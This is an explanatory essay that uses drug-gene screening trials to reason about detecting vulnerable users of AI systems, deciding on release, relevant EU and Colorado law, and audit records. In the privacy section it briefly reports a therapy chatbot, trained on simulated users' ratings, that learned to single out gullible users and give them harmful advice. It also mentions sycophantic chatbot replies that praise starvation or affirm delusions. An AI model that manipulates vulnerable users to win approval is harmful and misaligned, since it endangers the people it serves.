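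In 2002 two research groups independently linked the reaction to HLA-B\*57:01, a variant of an immune-system gene. Mallal, Phillips and colleagues then tested whether screening for the variant would prevent the reaction (*HLA-B\*5701 Screening for Hypersensitivity to Abacavir*, 2008). In their trial, PREDICT-1, they randomly divided 1,956 patients in 19 countries into two groups. In one group, a laboratory tested everyone before treatment, and carriers of the variant did not get abacavir. In the other, patients got abacavir as usual, and the laboratory tested their stored blood at the end. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was in which group.

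The reaction to abacavir is hard to diagnose because its symptoms resemble those of infections and other drugs' side effects. In earlier blinded trials, doctors had diagnosed it in 2 to 7 per cent of patients who weren't taking abacavir. Mallal and colleagues therefore followed each diagnosis with a skin patch test, which shows whether the immune system reacts to the drug. The patch test can't replace the gene test because it works only on people who have already taken abacavir.

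| Reaction | Screened first | Not screened | Number needed to screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by skin test | 0 of 802 (0%) | 23 of 842 (2.7%) | 37 |
| Diagnosed by a doctor | 27 of 803 (3.4%) | 66 of 847 (7.8%) | 23 |

The number needed to screen is how many people a doctor has to test to prevent one case:

1 / (rate without screening − rate with screening)

This is 1 / 0.0273, or about 37, for confirmed reactions and 1 / (0.0779 − 0.0336), or about 23, for diagnosed reactions. The true number may lie between the two, because the skin test could have missed some real reactions. Six carriers had the symptoms but a negative skin test.

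Among the unscreened patients with complete results, 48 carried the variant and 23 of them had a confirmed reaction, so the positive predictive value was 47.9 per cent. None of the 794 patients without the variant had a confirmed reaction, so the negative predictive value (the share of people with a negative result who are safe) was 100 per cent. Screening would therefore have kept abacavir from about one patient who could tolerate it for every patient it protected, which is acceptable when a doctor can prescribe another drug.

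GlaxoSmithKline, which sold abacavir, paid for the trial, and Mallal owned a company that was seeking a patent on the gene test. Because the trial was blinded, it is hard to see how either interest could have produced such a clear result. In July 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended screening every patient before treatment.

### How a loose definition of harm hid a good marker

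A screening test's sensitivity is the share of affected people it catches, not a party's sensitivity to harm. Ma and colleagues report that the abacavir marker caught only 46 to 78 per cent of reactions in studies that relied on symptoms, but 94 to 100 per cent in studies that used the skin test. The marker was equally good in both, but the studies based on symptoms had counted many people who were ill for other reasons, which no marker for abacavir reactions could have predicted.

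The problem is worse where real reactions are rare. Suppose doctors wrongly diagnose a reaction in 3 per cent of patients, and a marker catches every real reaction but, for simplicity, none of the false ones. If 2.7 per cent of patients really react, the marker will seem to catch 2.7 / 5.7, or 47 per cent, of diagnosed reactions. If only 0.27 per cent do, it will seem to catch 8 per cent. According to Mallal and colleagues, this is how some researchers came to believe, wrongly, that the test missed most reactions in racial groups that seldom carry the variant. A later American study that used the skin test found that the marker caught all confirmed reactions in both Black and white patients.

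The invented city could dismiss a good marker in the same way. Only 400 of the 4,000 people who lose a payment each year have guardians, so having a guardian has a sensitivity of 10 per cent as a marker for losing a payment. But most of the other 3,600 lose their payments for different reasons. If the team counts only people who lose a payment because the assistant mistook the person typing for the claimant, the marker might identify most of them.

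Defining who is at risk is a bigger obstacle for a chatbot that tries to recognize people in crisis, because there is no physical test for a delusion. Clinicians often disagreed about ChatGPT's replies to distressed users, and they would probably also disagree about which users were in danger. A developer should measure that disagreement before attributing errors to the detector.

### A standard test that misses most of the people it looks for

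Fluoropyrimidines, which include fluorouracil and capecitabine, are common chemotherapy drugs. An enzyme called DPD breaks down more than 80 per cent of a dose of fluorouracil, so a normal dose can poison someone who has too little of the enzyme. *Survey-based perspectives and reported barriers to DPYD testing among U.S. oncologists* (Tohme, Salloum and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 7 per cent of patients have a partial deficiency caused by a variant of the DPYD gene. About 1 in 1,000 has a complete deficiency.

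The European Medicines Agency has recommended testing before treatment since 2020. Laboratories can measure the patient's blood level of uracil, which DPD breaks down, or look for four variants of the DPYD gene. The FDA did not add boxed warnings, its strongest kind, until October 2025 for capecitabine and February 2026 for fluorouracil, according to University of Michigan's *How U-M research helped inform new FDA warning to protect cancer patients*. FDA's *Safety labeling update for capecitabine and fluorouracil (5-FU)* says doctors should now test for DPYD variants before starting either drug unless the patient needs treatment immediately.

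The standard variants come largely from research on people of European descent, so testing for them can miss variants that matter more in other populations. It also misses many Europeans with the deficiency. In *Genotype-Phenotype Predictive Gap in Pre-Emptive Screening of DPD Deficiency*, Salerno, De Luca and colleagues (2026) measured enzyme activity in 687 Italians, found a deficiency in 94, and checked how many of those 94 the standard test would have caught.

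| Gene test | Deficient people caught (of 94) | Others wrongly flagged (of 593) | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard markers | 12 (12.8%) | 14 (2.4%) | 46% |
| Standard markers, rare variants and a pair of common ones | 33 (35.1%) | 49 (8.3%) | 40% |

The PPV is almost the same as in the abacavir trial, but the abacavir marker caught every confirmed case and the standard markers caught one in eight. A doctor who looked only at the PPV would not see the difference. Salerno and colleagues compared the markers with enzyme activity in the laboratory and did not record who became ill, so some of the people the markers missed might have tolerated a full dose.

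*Identification of a large DPYD gene deletion undetected by standard genotyping* (Delcuratolo, Rodriquenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a 67-year-old Italian man with stomach cancer who tested negative for all four DPYD variants in the standard test and started capecitabine at the full dose. Eight days later he was in an emergency department with severe diarrhoea. He then developed septic shock and spent 25 days in hospital. One of his two copies of the gene was missing a long stretch that included three of the four places the test examined. At those places the test could read only his healthy copy, so the result came back normal.

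An AI detector can make the same kind of mistake. Software that looks for worrying messages will classify someone who has stopped writing as safe, and it won't flag a person whose guardian types for them.

### Markers that depend on ancestry

Carbamazepine, a drug for epilepsy, occasionally causes a reaction in which the skin blisters and peels away, and some patients die of it. The gene variant HLA-B\*15:02 greatly raises the risk. In *Pharmacogenomics of antibacterial and antiviral therapies*, Smatti, Jan and Yassine (2026) mention screening for it as one of the field's successes. More than one person in ten carries the variant in parts of South-East Asia, but it is very rare in people of European descent. They can still have severe reactions, some linked to another variant, HLA-A\*31:01, so a negative test for HLA-B\*15:02 does little to rule out a severe reaction for them.

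Screening also takes more work when the marker is rarer. According to Ma and colleagues, 5 to 8 per cent of white people carry the abacavir variant, compared with 0.26 to 3.6 per cent in the African-American, Asian and Hispanic populations studied. If about half of all carriers react, as in PREDICT-1, doctors would have to screen roughly 800 people in the population with the lowest frequency to prevent one confirmed reaction. American guidelines nevertheless recommend testing everyone, which avoids having to guess a patient's ancestry.

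A developer can't assume a detector that works in one country will work in another, because speakers of one language may express despair directly while speakers of another may complain of headaches.

### A trial in which the wrong patients improved

Testing for one gene at a time is slow, so some hospitals test for many at once. Swen, van der Wouden and colleagues (2023) tried this in seven European countries in the PREPARE study, reported in *A 12-gene pharmacogenetic panel to prevent adverse drug reactions*. Doctors in one group used the test results to choose drugs and doses, while doctors in the other prescribed as usual. The main result was about 30 per cent fewer adverse reactions in the group whose doctors used the test results.

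Swen's slides (2023) give an odds ratio of 0.70, so that figure refers to the odds of a reaction. The rate of reactions fell by about a quarter. *Pre-emptive pharmacogenetic testing in Italy* (Valz Gris, Cristiano and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts for all patients and for those with an actionable variant, meaning one that called for a change to their prescription. Subtracting the second set of counts from the first lets us calculate the rates for everyone else.

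| Patients | Adverse reactions with gene-guided prescribing | Adverse reactions with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| With an actionable variant | 21.0% | 27.7% |
| Without one | about 22% | about 29% |
| All | 21.5% | 28.6% |

Reactions fell just as much among the patients in the second row, even though the test gave doctors no reason to change these patients' prescriptions. Something other than the genetic advice must explain at least that part of the fall. Patients knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms, so those who knew a test had guided their treatment may have worried less about a headache. Critics also pointed out that more patients dropped out of one group than the other.

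The PREPARE researchers replied with a new analysis that adjusted for differences between the groups. *PHOENIX* (Lip, Pepler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect across all patients shrank to 13 per cent and was no longer statistically significant, while the effect in patients with actionable variants grew to 39 per cent. One would expect this if the test works. But the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data, so it is more a reason to run another trial than proof that the test works. PHOENIX, a pilot trial in Glasgow, assigns individual patients at random and has experts judge the outcomes without knowing which group each patient was in. It was due to stop recruiting at the end of September 2026.

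Other markers have held up less well than the one for abacavir. Mokbel, Weedon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating genotype–treatment interactions for high-risk medications in British general practice*, looked for a well-known link between a gene variant and muscle damage from statins, which lower cholesterol. They found no sign that the variant made the drugs more harmful in data on more than 60,000 statin users. They caution that medical records don't show precisely who had muscle damage, so a loose definition of harm may have hidden a real effect here too.

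A developer who switches on a crisis detector and then sees fewer complaints should check whether complaints fell just as much among users the detector never flagged, the same comparison that exposed the problem in PREPARE. If they did, the detector probably isn't the cause.

### Getting the result in time

In PREDICT-1, half of the confirmed reactions had begun by the eighth day of treatment. PHOENIX aims to return its genetic results about ten days after the patient gives a sample, when the patient may already be taking the drug. Lip and colleagues will therefore count the reactions that happen before the result arrives. In Tohme and colleagues' survey of American oncologists, 19 per cent named slow results as a barrier to DPYD testing and 34 per cent tested routinely. Only 47 of the 5,525 doctors invited completed the survey, and they did so before the new warnings, so the figures are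 rough and probably out of date.

McDermott, Tsakiroglou and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacogenomics in the UK National Health Service*, describe one way to avoid the delay, which is to test people before they need any particular drug and store the result in their records. Prescribers can then see it immediately.

Fast screening matters even more for chatbots than for doctors, because a detector that recognizes a crisis only after the conversation has ended can help with later conversations but can't change the replies the person has already read.

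### A detector for guardians

Suppose the invented city buys software that reads each chat and guesses whether a guardian is typing. It correctly flags 90 per cent of guardians (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95 per cent of other people unflagged (its specificity). A salesperson could fairly call it more than 90 per cent accurate.

| Invented case | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
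| People with guardians | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,950 | 189,050 | 199,000 |
| All users | 10,850 | 189,150 | 200,000 |

Of the 10,850 people flagged, 900 have a guardian, so the PPV is 8.3 per cent. If *p* is the group's share of users, the general formula is:

PPV = sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The PPV is low mainly because the group is small. For half of its flags to be correct, the software would need a specificity of about 99.5 per cent.

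Whether 8.3 per cent is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. If a caseworker phones each of them for 15 minutes, the calls will take about 2,700 hours a year, more than one full-time job. If the assistant just asks "Are you applying for yourself or for someone else?", a person flagged by mistake loses a few seconds and is unlikely to mind.

The city can check the software much as PREDICT-1 checked the gene test. It would run the detector on a sample of chats without acting on the flags, then compare them with what caseworkers later find. During this trial, a caseworker should review each form before any payment stops. A developer can't ethically leave suicidal users without help to measure a detector, so for those users it would have to compare the new detector with the existing safeguards.

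### Age prediction and crisis detection in chatbots

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The software uses signs such as how long an account has existed and when it is active to estimate whether its user is under 18. Adults whom the software wrongly treats as teenagers can prove their age, for example with a selfie.

The same hypothetical detector, with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity, would do very differently at finding teenagers and finding people in crisis:

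| Group sought | Share of users | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Under-18s (hypothetical share) | 10% | 67% |
| People with guardians (invented) | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| People whose chats in a given week explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent (OpenAI's October 2025 estimate) | 0.15% | 2.6% |

Among 800 million weekly users, the detector would find about 1.1 million of the 1.2 million people in the last row and wrongly flag about 40 million others. No company's staff could contact that many people, but a chatbot could reasonably show all of them a helpline number.

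A single accuracy figure is not enough to judge such systems. If 10 per cent of users are under 18, software that classifies everybody as an adult is 90 per cent accurate but identifies no minors. Developers should publish separate figures for the share of minors the software misses and the share of adults it wrongly flags, with both broken down by age. A 17-year-old presumably uses a chatbot much like a 19-year-old does, so most mistakes are likely to involve users close to 18. The software may also misclassify adults whose writing resembles a younger person's, such as people with learning disabilities or people writing in a second language.

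Even perfect age prediction would solve only part of the problem, because age only weakly indicates who is at risk of the most serious harm. In the five early lawsuits over deaths described above, three of the people who died were adults.

Crisis detection should be the better marker because it is aimed at the danger itself, but its record so far is mixed. The Youth AI Safety Institute's test conversations on more than a dozen new teenage accounts triggered no alerts to parents. If each account had a 22 per cent chance of triggering an alert, twelve independent accounts would have produced at least one about 95 per cent of the time. But if OpenAI is right that the alerts weren't active yet, the test is weak evidence of how well the software recognizes a crisis.

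Alerts to parents also show the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. A company can catch more crises by lowering the alert threshold, but parents who get three false alarms about a school essay on *Hamlet* may ignore a fourth alert that is real. Teenagers who know that the software reports them may also stop confiding in it, or move to a chatbot without alerts.

### Screening some people or protecting everyone

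The city doesn't need a detector if the assistant asks everyone whose claim it is. If the question always works, asking only the people flagged would save 360 payments a year (40 per cent of 900), while asking everyone would save all 400. Saving the extra 40 would require asking another 189,150 people, or about 4,700 for each payment. At five seconds a person, that is less than seven hours of users' time per payment, but nobody would notice their own five seconds. Asking everyone would also help people the detector wasn't designed to find, such as a mother claiming for her disabled child.

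The answer changes if the protection takes a lot of staff time. Phoning everyone for 15 minutes would take caseworkers nearly 1,200 hours for each extra payment saved. The city would do better to phone only those who say they are applying for somebody else.

Nobody benefits when a chatbot praises starvation or agrees with a user that the television is sending them messages, so a developer should prevent both for every user without trying to work out who is ill. Screening makes sense only for protections that would make the system worse for people who don't need them. For example, treating every mention of death as an emergency would make a chatbot much less useful to nurses, novelists and philosophy students.

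The case against relying on universal protection is that developers can't foresee every dangerous reply, and some replies, such as advice to cut calories, are dangerous only for certain people. A chatbot that gives this advice to most people who ask needs a way to find out whether a user has an eating disorder. Asking is usually better than guessing, but people with an eating disorder may deny it, so a developer may need to use both methods.

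### Privacy and stigma

A doctor who finds the abacavir variant can prescribe another drug without telling anyone else. A chatbot that detects a crisis infers something far more sensitive, usually without asking, from conversations the person may have thought were private. If the company keeps a list of such users, which would include many people by mistake, a hacker could steal it or a court could order the company to hand it over.

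Age checks have a similar drawback. An adult whom the software mistakes for a minor may have to send a company a photograph of their face to correct the error, and those who refuse keep the restricted version.

People with guardians have often had others decide things for them. If the assistant switches to simpler words or refuses to answer whenever it suspects that a user has a guardian, it may insult the people it is meant to protect. The city can avoid most of this by choosing a response that would suit someone flagged by mistake, using the flag only within the current chat, and deleting it afterwards.

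Flagging a user as vulnerable can also put them at risk if the flag is misused, whether by other people or by the model itself. The therapy chatbot trained on simulated users' ratings, for example, learned to identify the gullible ones and give them harmful advice. A developer who tells a model which users are vulnerable should make sure that the model isn't also learning to win their approval or keep them talking.

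### Genes stay the same, but people's circumstances don't

The comparison with pharmacogenomics is weakest on how long a result stays valid. A patient's genes barely change over a lifetime, so a hospital can test once and keep using the result. But a person can go from coping to suicidal within a day, and someone who loses a job may depend on a benefits payment by the end of the month. An earlier screening result would miss both people, and a flag might stay on someone else's record for years after they had recovered.

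Records of even a fairly stable trait go out of date. Suppose the invented city keeps a register of people with guardians, and every year 200 of the 1,000 guardianships end and 200 new ones begin. A register that was perfect in January will miss 200 people by the next January and include 200 who now manage their own affairs. The city would have to update the register constantly, whereas asking at the start of each claim always gets a current answer.

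People can also change their behaviour to avoid detection, whereas a patient can't hide a gene variant from a laboratory. A 15-year-old can claim to be 25 and borrow a parent's account, and a person who wants to keep talking about suicide can call it research for a novel. A detector's error rates therefore describe how it performed on the people in its test, before users learned to get past it.

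## Deciding whether to release, and watching for those who were missed

Suppose the team in the invented city has finished its tests, and the supplier has time for only one change before the launch date. It offers three:

- It could make the wording clearer, which would prevent a quarter of the lost payments among people without guardians.
- It could make the assistant ask at the start whose claim it is. This would prevent nine in ten of the lost payments among people with guardians.
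- It could add the question and also send every guardian's form to a caseworker for checking. This would protect nearly everyone with a guardian, but caseworkers would have less time for other claims, and 300 more people without guardians would lose a payment.

| Change (invented case) | People with guardians who lose a payment | Everyone else who loses one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 (40%) | 3,600 (1.81%) | 4,000 |
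| Clearer wording | 400 (40%) | 2,700 (1.36%) | 3,100 |
| Question | 40 (4%) | 3,600 (1.81%) | 3,640 |
| Question and check | 10 (1%) | 3,900 (1.96%) | 3,910 |

More testing won't settle which change is best, because that depends on how the city weighs harm to one group against harm to everyone else.

### Three rules that disagree

If the city wants to minimise total harm, it should choose the clearer wording, which saves 900 payments, while the question saves 360. The argument for this rule is that every lost payment matters, whoever loses it. A single parent who can't pay the rent gains nothing from belonging to a group with a low harm rate. But this choice leaves the harm rate for people with guardians unchanged at 40 per cent.

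Counting payments is also a crude way to measure harm. Someone with a guardian may have no savings and may not know why the money stopped. If losing a payment is more than 2.5 times as bad for them as for other people (900 divided by 360), the question prevents more harm than the clearer wording. The city would have to defend its estimate of that ratio, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

The city could instead cap the harm to any group. For example, it could rule out any option under which a group loses payments at a rate above 5 per cent, then pick the remaining option with the fewest losses. Under this rule, it would choose the question alone. A cap is easy to state in advance, and it stops the city from sacrificing a small group to reduce total losses. However, any particular number is somewhat arbitrary, and the result depends on how the team defines the groups. If it combined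 the people who have guardians with 19,000 others who get help with forms, the combined rate would be about 3.7 per cent, and the unchanged assistant would meet the cap.

Giving priority to the worst off leads to a different choice again. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that social and economic inequalities should be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged", which he called the difference principle. Here it favours the question and check, which does most for people with guardians. Compared with the question alone, this option saves 30 more of their payments but loses 300 other people's, and some of those 300 people may be just as poor.

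Rawls defended his principles by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know their place in society. The economist John Harsanyi objected that such people would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the best average outcome. In the invented city, people reasoning this way would prefer the clearer wording, which gives a random user a 1.55 per cent chance of losing a payment, against 1.82 per cent with the question. Rawls thought people would have no basis for estimating their chances and wouldn't risk an outcome they couldn't accept.

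He also meant the principle to apply to a society's basic institutions, and later wrote that it wasn't for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. A welfare system is arguably a basic institution, so the principle is more relevant to a benefits assistant than to a photo editor, but he didn't offer it as a test for software.

For a small team, a cap followed by the lowest total seems the most workable rule. Nobody has to weight each person's suffering, and the cap rules out the worst outcomes for small groups. The team should choose the cap and define the groups before it sees the results. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick a cap that the assistant already meets.

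### Someone is always worst off

A fair release decision compares the system with what people have now. Every system serves some group worst, so a developer that waited until no group was worst off would never release anything. Withholding a useful system can also harm people.

Suppose the invented city's residents currently rely on an overstretched helpline, and 6,000 of them lose a payment each year. The 1,000 people with guardians deal with a specialist clerk, and only 50 of them lose one. Releasing the unchanged assistant would reduce the total from 6,000 to 4,000, but raise the number among people with guardians from 50 to 400. Refusing to release it would protect those 350 people, but 2,350 more of the other residents would lose a payment.

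The city could avoid this choice by keeping the clerk for guardians and releasing the assistant to everyone else. If all the guardians went on using the clerk, 3,650 people a year would lose a payment. Adding the clearer wording would reduce that to 2,750. But the city might be planning to pay for the assistant by cutting the clerk's job. From here on, we assume that the city does cut the job, and that it launches the assistant with the question about whose claim it is.

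### Options short of refusal

| Option | Evidence that would justify it | In the invented city |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude a use | Failures cluster in one kind of request, and the assistant reliably declines it | The assistant stops advising on documents for someone else's claim |
| Send a group to a person | The group is easy to identify, and staff have time and make fewer mistakes | Calling 1,000 guardians for 15 minutes each takes 250 hours a year |
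| Warn users | A trial shows that people who see the warning make fewer mistakes | Guardians see "send your client's statements, not your own" |
| Fund an affected institution | Expected cases exceed what its staff can handle | The city pays for another legal-aid adviser |
| Delay | A specific repair or test could change the decision, and it has a date | Launch waits six weeks for a retest |

Warnings are the easiest option to add, and teams probably overuse them. A warning relies on the user to catch mistakes, and the person with a guardian never sees the screen. The team should judge a warning by how many wrong forms arrive, because a guardian can click "I understand" without reading it.

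Funding may still be necessary after a successful repair. With the question in place, the legal-aid office would get 364 cases a year (a tenth of 3,640), 64 more than it can handle. The money has to arrive before launch because hiring and training an adviser takes months.

Delaying release also does harm, because the helpline loses 2,360 more payments a year than the assistant with the question would, or almost 200 a month. That is a good reason not to wait for perfect evidence, but it doesn't justify skipping a one-week test of a group that might be losing 40 per cent of its payments. Refusing to release the system makes sense when the harm is severe or permanent and the developer cannot reliably keep the system away from the people it endangers.

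### What European law requires

Most of the testing duties in the European Union's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for benefits. Two of the Act's articles directly concern vulnerable groups.

Article 9 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must test the system before release against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups.

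Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private ones such as companies that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment covers which groups the system is likely to affect, the specific harms they face, how people will oversee the system, and what the body will do if something goes wrong, including how it handles complaints. The body must send the results to the authority that supervises the market and update the assessment when circumstances change.

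Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as benefits. For AI in regulated products, Article 9 will apply from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, reports that only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

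Systems on the market before these dates are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, so a city that launched one today could have more than three years before either article applied to it.

The amendment also allows developers and users of AI to process sensitive personal data, such as information about health or ethnicity, to detect bias, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. The European Union added that this creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk.

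Articles 9 and 27 leave the choice between the three decision rules to judgement. Article 9 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or expressly require a separate threshold for each group, so a provider could set one threshold for the average and merely "consider" the rest. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is only a minimum, so national governments may be able to require more.

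The hypothetical assistant might not count as high-risk, because the classification depends largely on a system's intended purpose, and the assistant's official purpose is to answer questions. The city's payment software relies on those answers, although nobody intended it to.

### What Colorado's law adds

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law dropped the old one's general duty of care and its annual impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. The remaining provisions mostly help people after a decision has gone against them.

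The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, including those about public benefits. An organization that uses such a tool to refuse or reduce somebody's benefits must explain the tool's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can ask to correct wrong data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", to have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must look at the primary evidence rather than simply defer to the software. Notices must be reasonably accessible to disabled people and people with limited English.

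The duties start on 1 January 2027. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). But in late November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave that start date in *A view from DC* (2026). California's new rules on automated decisions begin the same day but don't cover public benefits.

Enforcement in Colorado may be light at first. The state has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", as quoted in Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must also give the organization 60 days to fix it before suing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

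The law would probably do little for people with guardians in the invented city. It exempts chatbots that only provide information, as long as nobody intends them for important decisions and a usage policy forbids using their answers to make such decisions. Even without that exemption, a client whose guardian sends the wrong bank statement might have no right to an explanation that mentions the assistant. The guardian makes the mistake before anyone decides the claim, and the caseworker who then rejects the form may not be using AI.

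In 2023 the US standards agency NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which leaves organizations to decide how much risk to tolerate.

### Releasing in stages

A repair that worked in tests may fail with real users, so mistakes should be easy to undo in the first stage of a release. The invented city could let residents use the assistant normally but require a caseworker to phone them before the payment software stops their money. A wrong bank statement would then lead to a phone call instead of the loss of someone's rent money.

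Before launch, the team should write a separate stopping rule for each group it is worried about. A rule based on the overall rate would be useless here, because the guardian group barely affects that rate.

Suppose the team expects the question to reduce the guardian group's rate to 4 per cent. It decides to pause if at least four of the first 30 guardians' claims would have led to a lost payment without the phone call.

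| True rate in the guardian group (invented) | Chance that the rule pauses the release |
|---|---|
| 4% | 3% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 88% |
| 40% | More than 99.9% |

The rule rarely interrupts a release that is going as planned, and it would almost certainly catch the original fault. It would miss a rate of 10 per cent about two times in three, so the team needs another check after perhaps 200 claims.

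A small pilot can take too long to reach 30 people with guardians. If the city started with a random tenth of its residents, it would see about 100 such people a year and wait nearly four months for the first 30. It should invite guardians from the whole city into the first stage, while the phone calls still protect their clients.

Institutions need stopping rules too. The city could stop adding users if the wait for a legal-aid appointment exceeded six weeks. Somebody outside the project should have the power to pause it, because people who have promised a launch date will find reasons to carry on. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update even though its testers were uneasy about it.

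### Finding the people who were missed

Stopping rules protect only the groups that the team has named. To hear from others, the city needs to let people report harm without an account, a case number or English. It could print a phone number and a short form on every refusal letter, in the languages residents speak. Neighbours, relatives and advisers should be able to report a problem on someone's behalf, and the person reporting shouldn't have to know that AI was involved.

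Many people still won't report anything, so the team should also contact some of them, ideally those whose payments have stopped. People with guardians make up a tenth of those who lose a payment because of the original assistant. To have a 95 per cent chance of reaching at least one person with a guardian, the team would need to interview 598 random users but only 29 people the assistant had harmed.

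In practice, some payments stop for unrelated reasons. If half of the stopped payments did, and those cases involve hardly any guardians, the number of calls needed rises to about 59, which would still take only a few days. The caller should ask who filled in the form, where the advice came from and what happened next. A team that had never thought about guardians could discover them this way, along with claimants who had never used the assistant.

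### What a supplier's system card can add

The city may be buying an assistant built on a large company's model. Such companies usually publish a system card, a report on the tests they ran before release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards have included results on conversations about suicide and self-harm, which a buyer can use as a starting point.

The buyer should check how many conversations the company tested, how long they were, in which languages, and whether any group did worse than with the previous model. The card describes only the model, so the city has to test for itself what happens when it adds its own instructions, forms and payment software. That test should include cases involving people with guardians, whom a general-purpose card is unlikely to mention.

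### The record a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer, such as an auditor or a city councillor, needs a record of who could have been harmed and what the team did about it. The main part can fit on a page or two:

| Party (invented case) | Test | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with guardians | 200 cases with the question added | 8 would lose a payment (4%; 95% interval 2–8%) | Release with phone calls; check again after 200 real claims |
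| Disabled children whose parents claim for them | 12 cases | No failures, but a rate of up to 22% remains possible | Test 60 more before the phone calls end |
| Legal-aid office | Workload estimate | 64 more cases a year than it can handle | Fund an adviser before launch |
| Payment software | 300 stored questions | 2 payments wrongly stopped | Block automatic stops |
| People who get the assistant's advice from a printed leaflet | None | Unknown | Ask about leaflets in the follow-up calls |

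The record needs the interval as well as the estimate. In the first row, the measured rate is below the 5 per cent cap, but the true rate could be above it, so the team hasn't yet shown that the assistant complies. The last row is just as important, because a reviewer who sees only the tested parties will assume the list was complete.

The record should also include the decision rule, the date the team adopted it and any later changes. If the cap rose from 3 to 5 per cent the day after the results came in, the reviewer should ask why. The team should also record objections from testers and from the groups, along with its answers.

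Finally, one named person, rather than "the project board", should accept the remaining risk in writing, because each member of a board can assume that somebody else read the table. That person should have the authority to stop the assistant and sign for specific risks, such as "up to 8 per cent of people with guardians may lose a payment". The acceptance should expire on a fixed date, or earlier if the supplier changes the model, so that somebody has to recheck the empty rows.
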